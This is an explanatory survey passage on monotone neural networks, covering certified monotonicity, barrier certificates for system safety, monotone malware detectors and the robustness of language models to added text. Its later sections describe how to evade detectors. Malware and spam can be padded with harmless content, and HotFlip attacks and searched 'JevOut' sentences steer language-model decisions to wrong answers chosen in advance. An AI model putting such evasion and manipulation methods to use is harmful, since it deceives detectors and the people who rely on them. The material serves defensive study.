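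Fingerhut and colleagues add the width to the training loss, so that the network learns a good split along with the task. They compared the results with CROWN, which bounds each neuron between linear functions, and α-CROWN, which also optimises those functions. On eight-layer networks with one input, the corner bounds were 5% wider than the true range, CROWN's were 26% wider and α-CROWN's were 0.2% wider. The corner bounds took 0.2 milliseconds to compute, CROWN's took 54 milliseconds and α-CROWN's took 4.3 seconds.

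The method did badly on shallow networks. With two layers, its bounds were almost six times as wide as the true range, while bounds from a standard method that passes geometric shapes called zonotopes through the network were only 8% too wide. The design reduced accuracy only slightly. The network's R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, was at most 0.011 below that of an unconstrained network.

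### Proving monotonicity after training

A developer can also train a network without sign restrictions and prove afterwards that it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this by finding the network's smallest slope with respect to each input that has a required direction. If none of these slopes is negative, the network is monotone.

Take this network for x between 0 and 1:

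f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network has a negative weight, but its slope is 2 up to x = 0.5 and 1 after that, so it is monotone. To prove this mechanically, let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the first and second neuron are on, and 0 otherwise. The slope is then 2z₁ − z₂. It would be −1 if only the second neuron were on, but no input produces that case. Linear inequalities that relate z₁ and z₂ to x exclude it, so the minimum slope is 1. Standard software can find this minimum by mixed-integer programming, which minimises a linear expression under linear inequalities when some variables must be whole numbers.

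During training, Liu and colleagues penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step. If they can't prove that the finished network is monotone, they make the penalty ten times as large and train again. The proof is necessary because violations can be hard to see. On the COMPAS data, they found a network that looked monotone for one person when they varied each input separately, but not when they varied several together.

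The proof took under four seconds for a layer of 100 neurons on a 48-core computer. An exact solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables, although the solver can stop early once it has shown that the minimum is at least 0. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but a monotone network can fail the test because it can contain blocks that are not monotone.

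The method can accept networks that a check of the weights' signs would reject. In one such network, 43% of the paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. On COMPAS, the method reached 68.8% accuracy, against 67.3% for the same structure with non-negative weights. Newer designs that are monotone by construction have passed 69%, so the method no longer has this advantage.

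### Repairing each prediction

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the network as it is and correct its predictions. Suppose a network values a house at €200,000 with two rooms, €190,000 with three and €210,000 with four. The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest one for any house with at most as many rooms and otherwise the same features:

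F(x) = the largest f(x′) with x′ ≤ x in the monotone inputs and x′ = x in the others

The three-room house is now worth €200,000. F is monotone for any f, because raising x only adds candidates to the search. With several monotone inputs, the search must cover them jointly, since repairing one input at a time can leave violations.

A solver runs this search for every prediction. On a car dataset this took a few seconds, whereas finding the worst violation anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes for a single input. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network. Up to half of the points in the car data needed repairs, but these hardly affected accuracy. Sivaraman and colleagues also retrain the network on the violations the solver finds, which can improve accuracy, but the guarantee comes from the envelope.

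| Approach | What is certainly monotone | When the work is done | Where it stops scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone by construction | The network, for any weights | During design | No separate proof needed |
| Train, then prove | The network, for its final weights | After each training run | Around 1,000 neurons for an exact proof |
| Envelope | The repaired predictions only | At every prediction | When the solver is too slow for the user |

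A proof made after training covers only one set of weights, as *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) points out, so every update requires a new proof. Both solver methods also rely on ReLU or similar activations. The exact check is even harder for sigmoid networks, although Liu and colleagues can handle smooth activations by bounding them with straight-line segments.

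### Proving that a system stays safe

Monotonicity can also help prove that a physical system never reaches a dangerous state. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, published in November 2026, Alavi and colleagues consider systems that move in steps from a state x to a state f(x, u), where u is a disturbance or a control input. On a motorway, x might list the density of cars on each stretch, and u might be the number of cars that join. The system is monotone if raising x or u never lowers any part of the next state. The unsafe set must be upper-closed, which means raising any number in an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

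Over a fixed number of steps, one simulation settles the matter if there is a highest starting state and a highest disturbance. Every other run stays below this one, so if it avoids the unsafe set, they all do. To cover all future time, Alavi and colleagues use a barrier certificate. This is a function B with three properties, for some limits γ ≤ δ < η:

- B is at most γ at every starting state.
- B is at least η at every unsafe state.
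- If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ after the next step.

A run therefore starts with B below δ and can never reach the unsafe states, where B is higher. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate.

This lets us check the third property on whole boxes of states. Leaving out the disturbance, the condition to check is that if B(l) ≤ δ, then B(f(u)) ≤ δ, where l and u are now the lower and upper corners of the box. This is enough because any x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ also has B(l) ≤ B(x) ≤ δ, and the condition then gives B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(u)) ≤ δ.

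For example, suppose a queue of length x, between 0 and 10, has length f(x) = 0.5x + 2 a minute later. It starts at 3 or less, and 7 or more is unsafe. Take B(x) = x, with γ = 3, δ = 6 and η = 7, and use the boxes from 0 to 7 and from 7 to 10. The first box passes because f(7) = 5.5, which is below 6. The second needs no check because B(7) is above 6. One call to the simulator is therefore enough to prove that the queue always stays safe.

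For larger systems, Alavi and colleagues train a Max-Monotone Network to serve as B. One branch takes the largest state variable, and others take the largest of several non-negative weighted sums. Each branch feeds its result into a small monotone network, and B is the smallest of the branch outputs. The loss adds up the squared violations of the corner conditions, so a loss of exactly 0 proves that the system is safe. If training does not reach 0, the method divides or shrinks the boxes, or checks K steps at once instead of one. On a model with two stretches of road, the one-step check needed 103,000 boxes, while the check with K = 100 needed four. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

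| Simulated system | State variables | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators, all linked | 9,000 | 9,007 | 7 minutes |
| Oscillators, linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along a gene's copy | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Alavi and colleagues compared their method with Fossil 2.0, which uses a solver to look for counterexamples, and with a method that samples densely and relies on a limit on how fast the system can change. With two populations, their method took 5 seconds and 9 samples, Fossil took 48 seconds and 1,000 samples, and the dense method took 86 seconds and a million samples. With three or more, the other two methods either reached the 12-hour time limit or ran out of memory. Neither of them assumes that the system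 is monotone, so the comparison mostly measures how much that assumption helps.

The choice of network mattered too. On the traffic and population models, an ordinary network with non-negative weights and a min-max network of similar size both failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours. However, the benchmarks suit the new design. In all of them, a state is unsafe when its largest variable exceeds a fixed limit, and one branch of the new network computes exactly that variable. Unsafe sets of other shapes may need more boxes. The theorem that the number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of variables assumes a fixed number of boxes, but halving the range of each of n variables would create 2ⁿ boxes.

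### Monotone parts in a system that is not monotone

Many systems have feedback that breaks monotonicity. In a gene network, each gene's product may stimulate the next gene while the last product suppresses the first. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify such a system from its parts. If the first gene receives −x instead of x from the last one, every gene is monotone in its own inputs. The minus sign moves into the matrix of connections, which the user must know.

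Each part i gets its own monotone network Bᵢ, and corner samples establish that

Bᵢ after the step ≤ λ · Bᵢ before the step + an allowance

where λ is a fixed number of at least 0. The allowance depends on the state of the part and on what it receives from the others. A condition on the connection matrix ensures that the allowances of all parts add up to 0 or less. The sum B of all the Bᵢ then satisfies B(next state) ≤ λ · B(state), so it can't become positive once it is 0 or less. It is at most 0 at the start and positive in the unsafe set, so the system stays safe.

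The method certified gene networks with 5 to 50 parts. The smallest took 0.4 minutes and 310 samples, and the largest took 15 minutes and 3,100 samples. Alavi and colleagues don't report running other verifiers on these examples, so it is unknown whether the method is faster.

The September certificate also proves less than the November ones. A state of the gene network counts as unsafe only if all 50 concentrations are at least 0.8, so the certificate does not rule out states where 49 of them exceed that level. The November certificates rule out any state where even one variable exceeds its limit.

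### What the certificates assume

All these proofs take the direction of each input's effect as given. Liu and colleagues, for instance, require a network that reads chest X-rays to predict a higher risk of disease for older patients. Their proof shows that the network obeys this requirement, but not that the requirement is medically correct.

The unsafe set also has to describe the real danger and be upper-closed. A traffic planner might want to rule out a full road next to an empty one. The set of such states is not upper-closed, because adding cars to the empty road ends the problem, so the November theorem doesn't apply.

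Both methods for dynamical systems require monotone dynamics, either in the whole system or in each part. Both use only a simulator, and no finite number of samples can prove it monotone, so the user must know this from the physics. Population dynamics are monotone if no species harms another, which excludes predators and prey. The oscillator dynamics are monotone only while the phases stay close together and the time steps are short. The simulation also forces each phase back into a fixed range after every step. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it, much as g − h does for a function, but the resulting bounds may be loose.

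Finally, the certificates apply only to a model of the real system. Fingerhut and colleagues bound the output of their network, so if it predicts the water level in a tank, the real level may still lie outside the bounds. The barrier certificates hold for the simulator, and apply to a real motorway only if the simulator reproduces the motorway's behaviour.

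## Malware detectors and language models that must withstand added content

People usually add facts to a knowledge graph because they have learned something, but an attacker may add content to change a verdict. Spammers, for example, pad messages with words from ordinary email to get past a filter, and malware authors pad programs with harmless code.

A detector can describe a program by the set S of features it contains, such as the permissions it requests or the functions it calls. It computes a score f(S) and flags the program if the score reaches a threshold t. If f is monotone, then for any set A of added features,

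f(S) ≥ t implies f(S ∪ A) ≥ t

so padding can't clear a flagged program. This is monotonicity under fact addition, with features in place of facts. Added features can still get a harmless program flagged, but attackers rarely want that.

### Why padding works, and what it costs to stop it

Suppose a malware detector for phones adds 3 points if an app sends text messages in the background and 2 if it reads the contact list, and flags any app with at least 4 points. An ordinary detector also learns to subtract 1 point for each component typical of harmless apps. A monotone detector can't subtract points, so it ignores those components.

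| App | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with both suspicious features | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| The same malware with two harmless components added | 3, cleared | 5, flagged |
| A harmless messaging app with the same four features | 3, cleared | 5, flagged |

The last two apps look identical to both detectors. The ordinary detector misses the padded malware, and the monotone one raises a false alarm about the messaging app. More generally, if a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too.

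### The first results, from 2018

Monotone malware detection goes back to two papers from 2018. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained monotone decision trees on data from 1.1 million Windows programs. They first went through 13 categories of features and kept the 8 that an attacker could easily change in one direction at most. Some of these needed rewriting:

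- A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.
- A program can import the same library in two ways, and its author can easily swap one for the other, so both count as a single feature.
- Counts became yes-or-no features, such as "opens at least 32 files".

The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6%, with 0.9% false alarms. The drop of about 13 points therefore reflects both the discarded features and the monotonicity constraint.

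Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either of two classifiers flagged it. A monotone classifier that detected 56% of malware and an ordinary one that detected 69% together detected 73%, with about 1% false alarms. Padding can lower that detection rate by at most 17 percentage points, the share that only the ordinary classifier catches. In late 2018, Microsoft similarly began running monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus. The monotone models detected less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else had caught.

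*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) constrains MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to non-negative weights. Adding an unused section to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the original network but only 0.6% past the constrained one. Recall fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while precision hardly changed (91.3% against 90.8%), so the constraint mainly led to more missed malware rather than more false alarms.

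The guarantee should have reduced the 0.6% to zero, but the encoding broke it. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with an end-of-file value, and training had made this value slightly raise the malware score. Added bytes replaced the padding, so adding content to the file removed something from the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding to contribute nothing to the score. An encoding can break a graph network's guarantee in the same way.

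An attacker who knew an ordinary spam filter's weights could get every spam message through by adding seven words on a 2006 dataset and four on a 2007 one. Requiring the weights to be non-negative stopped this attack completely, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 dataset and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one.

Non-negative weights don't stop added content from lowering the probability of "malicious" if the detector has separate outputs for "malicious" and "harmless" and compares them with softmax. Adding the same number to a feature's weights for both outputs changes both scores equally, so the softmax result stays the same. A feature with weights −1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless" therefore has the same effect as one with weights 0 and 1. The new weights are non-negative, but the feature still lowers the probability of "malicious". A single output with a sigmoid avoids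 this.

The guarantee also suits detectors that monitor a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's activity log can raise the predicted probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. The detector can stop the program as soon as this probability reaches the threshold, because no later activity could bring it back below.

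### Features that padding can lower

A monotone classifier gives no protection if padding can lower its input features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of byte histograms, which record each byte value's share of a file. If a suspicious value fills 50 of 100 bytes, adding 100 other bytes lowers its share from a half to a quarter. A share is a kind of average, so it has the same problem as the mean in graph networks.

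They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, using three sets of features. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features, including histograms. The selected set contains the EMBER features that no attack in a collection of examples had lowered. The hand-picked set has 40 features. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks malicious programs above harmless ones.

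| Features | Ordinary trees: AUC | Ordinary trees: samples still caught | Monotone trees: AUC | Monotone trees: samples still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Selected from EMBER | 93.8% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Hand-picked | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 100% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone trees were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. With the selected features, the ordinary trees also withstood every attack and had a higher AUC, so most of the protection in this test came from the choice of features. But the test doesn't rule out a new attack that could defeat the ordinary trees without lowering any feature.

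Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every detector that withstands a given set of changes is a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The simplest such feature is the detector's own verdict, which by assumption those changes can't turn from "malicious" to "harmless", so the theorem doesn't help a developer find useful features. The researchers designed their ERDALT system to learn them from examples of attacks. For instance, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and still caught 96% of the samples.

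### Constraining only the last step

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the cost of the constraint with a detector for Android apps called MalSets, published in November 2026. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the names of permissions and functions, and scores it in three steps:

1. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into a list of numbers, separately from the other strings. The weights may have either sign.
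2. The detector takes the largest number in each position over all strings.
3. It adds up the results with non-negative weights.

Adding a string doesn't change the lists of the other strings, so the maximums can't fall. The constraint in step 3 ensures that the score can't fall either. Without it, the last step could subtract the second maximum from the first, and an app with a single string with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.8. Adding a string with the numbers (0.2, 0.7) would leave the first maximum at 0.9 but raise the second to 0.7, so the score would fall to 0.2.

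Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores without attacks.

| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network with a fixed list of features | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

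MalSets scored about 10 points lower because of the constraint but still outperformed the ordinary versions of the three older types. The strongest attack got 96.5% of detected malware past the unconstrained version of MalSets and none past MalSets itself. The unconstrained version also lost its lead when the monthly updates included attacked malware. Its F1 score fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on the extent of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

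Part of the improvement over older monotone detectors comes from reading every string. The older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features chosen during training, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year. The monotone version of the new design reached only 35.0% with the fixed list. A short list also makes harmless and malicious apps look more alike. Herzog and colleagues estimate that, with the fixed list, 32% of the malware has visible features that a harmless app could match in full. That share falls to 3% when the detector reads every string.

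### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees assume that the attacker only adds features. *More Is Never Less* excludes removal and obfuscation, although both are feasible, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that deletions are often easy for an attacker. An attacker may also replace a feature with an equivalent one, or compress the whole program so that a detector can't read its contents without running it.

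The assumption about what an attacker can't do may also be wrong. Incer and colleagues count a missing trusted signature as suspicious because they assume attackers can't obtain one. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. If malware gains a trusted signature, the missing-signature feature falls from 1 to 0 and the guarantee no longer applies. For this reason, Microsoft leaves certificates out of its monotone models.

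Monotonicity doesn't protect the training data either. An attacker who gets suspicious features into harmless training examples can teach the next version of the detector to ignore them. Finally, the guarantee covers only malware that the detector flags before padding, and the 2018 trees missed 38% of unpadded malware.

### Attention is a weighted average

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most use a network called a transformer, in which each token has a list of numbers and attention layers pass information between tokens. To update one position, attention gives each token i a score sᵢ and a value vᵢ, and computes

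a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The shares a₁ to aₙ are the softmax of the scores, so they are positive and add up to 1, which makes the output a weighted average of the values. If the only token has the value 1, the output is 1. Adding a token with the same score and the value 0 gives each token a share of ½, and the output falls to 0.5. Non-negative weights elsewhere in the network don't prevent this, because neither value is negative.

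If the added token gets the share a, then

new output = (1 − a) · old output + a · value of the added token

so the output falls whenever the added token's value is below the old output. In an ordinary mean, a newcomer among n others has a share of only 1/(n + 1). Attention can give it almost everything. With a share of 0.9, the added token in the example would lower the output from 1 to 0.1.

A designer could replace the average with a maximum, as in MalSets, but full monotonicity would be a strange goal for a language model. Someone who writes "the mushroom is edible" and then adds "according to a book that was later withdrawn" wants the addition to affect the model's answer. Readers want an answer to stay the same after irrelevant additions and change after relevant ones, but monotonicity does not distinguish between them.

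### A language model with monotone parts

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, constrain only the feed-forward sublayers, which transform each token's numbers separately between attention steps. Attention stays unconstrained so that it can handle words such as "not". Each constrained sublayer computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

Here h is the token's list of numbers. The fixed matrix A turns h into scores along chosen directions, which might represent the severity of a risk. The network g has non-negative weights and increasing activations, and A⁺ converts its output back, where AA⁺ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the formula by A gives AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah). If one list scores at least as high as another in every direction, it still does after the sublayer.

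This order compares numbers inside the model, not texts. An added sentence can lower the scores in Ah through attention before they reach the sublayer, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its answer when someone adds text.

Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a summarisation model with 60 million parameters, about 24 million of them in the sublayers they replaced. They attacked it with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose and replace up to five tokens. An attack succeeds if it raises the model's loss by more than 10%. ROUGE-L measures how closely summaries of unmodified news articles match reference summaries.

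| Model | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69% | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned with monotone sublayers | 19% | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The constraint reduced quality only slightly and made the HotFlip attack much less successful. However, HotFlip replaces tokens instead of adding them. When Cooper and colleagues tested added text by putting disruptive tokens in front of the article, the loss rose by less than 1% in all three models, too little to show a benefit from the constraint.

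The HotFlip result may also overstate the model's robustness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint weakens the gradients that the attack follows. If so, HotFlip may miss harmful replacements that still exist. An attack that doesn't rely on this model's gradients would be a better test. Fleshman and colleagues ran one on their image classifiers by transferring attacks from an unconstrained network, and about 1% succeeded.

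### How often added text changes an answer

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how irrelevant text affects large language models available in mid-2026. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and asked each question 20 times with added text and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four benchmarks.

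This average combines gains on some questions with losses on others. After a correction for random variation, GPT-5.5's chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 1.4 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the benchmark. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, it fell by 4.3 to 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53.2 points on its worst tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a developer can't simply remove a few fragile questions from a test.

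These models answered with little or no reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues had the older GPT-4.1 reason step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of one benchmark fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning reduced the problem in newer models too, but did not eliminate it.

Irrelevant text seems to affect a model's answer partly through attention. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces such text to the position where the model produces its answer, and finds evidence that some parts of the attention layers copy a weighted mixture of information from several sources. Information copied in earlier layers can remain at that position even if later layers place no attention on the irrelevant tokens.

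Added text can change far more decisions when someone chooses it deliberately. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four systems, most of them small models, that choose from a fixed list of options. They added sentences that fitted the input and left the correct answer unchanged. A single neutral sentence moved 2.2% to 8.4% of initially correct decisions to a wrong option chosen in advance. When they searched for effective additions, with up to 64 attempts per decision, they moved 61.4% to 73.2%. Human reviewers judged 91.6% of a sample of the successful additions to be natural and to leave the correct answer unchanged. Tests with randomly chosen additions can therefore greatly underestimate how many decisions an attacker could change.
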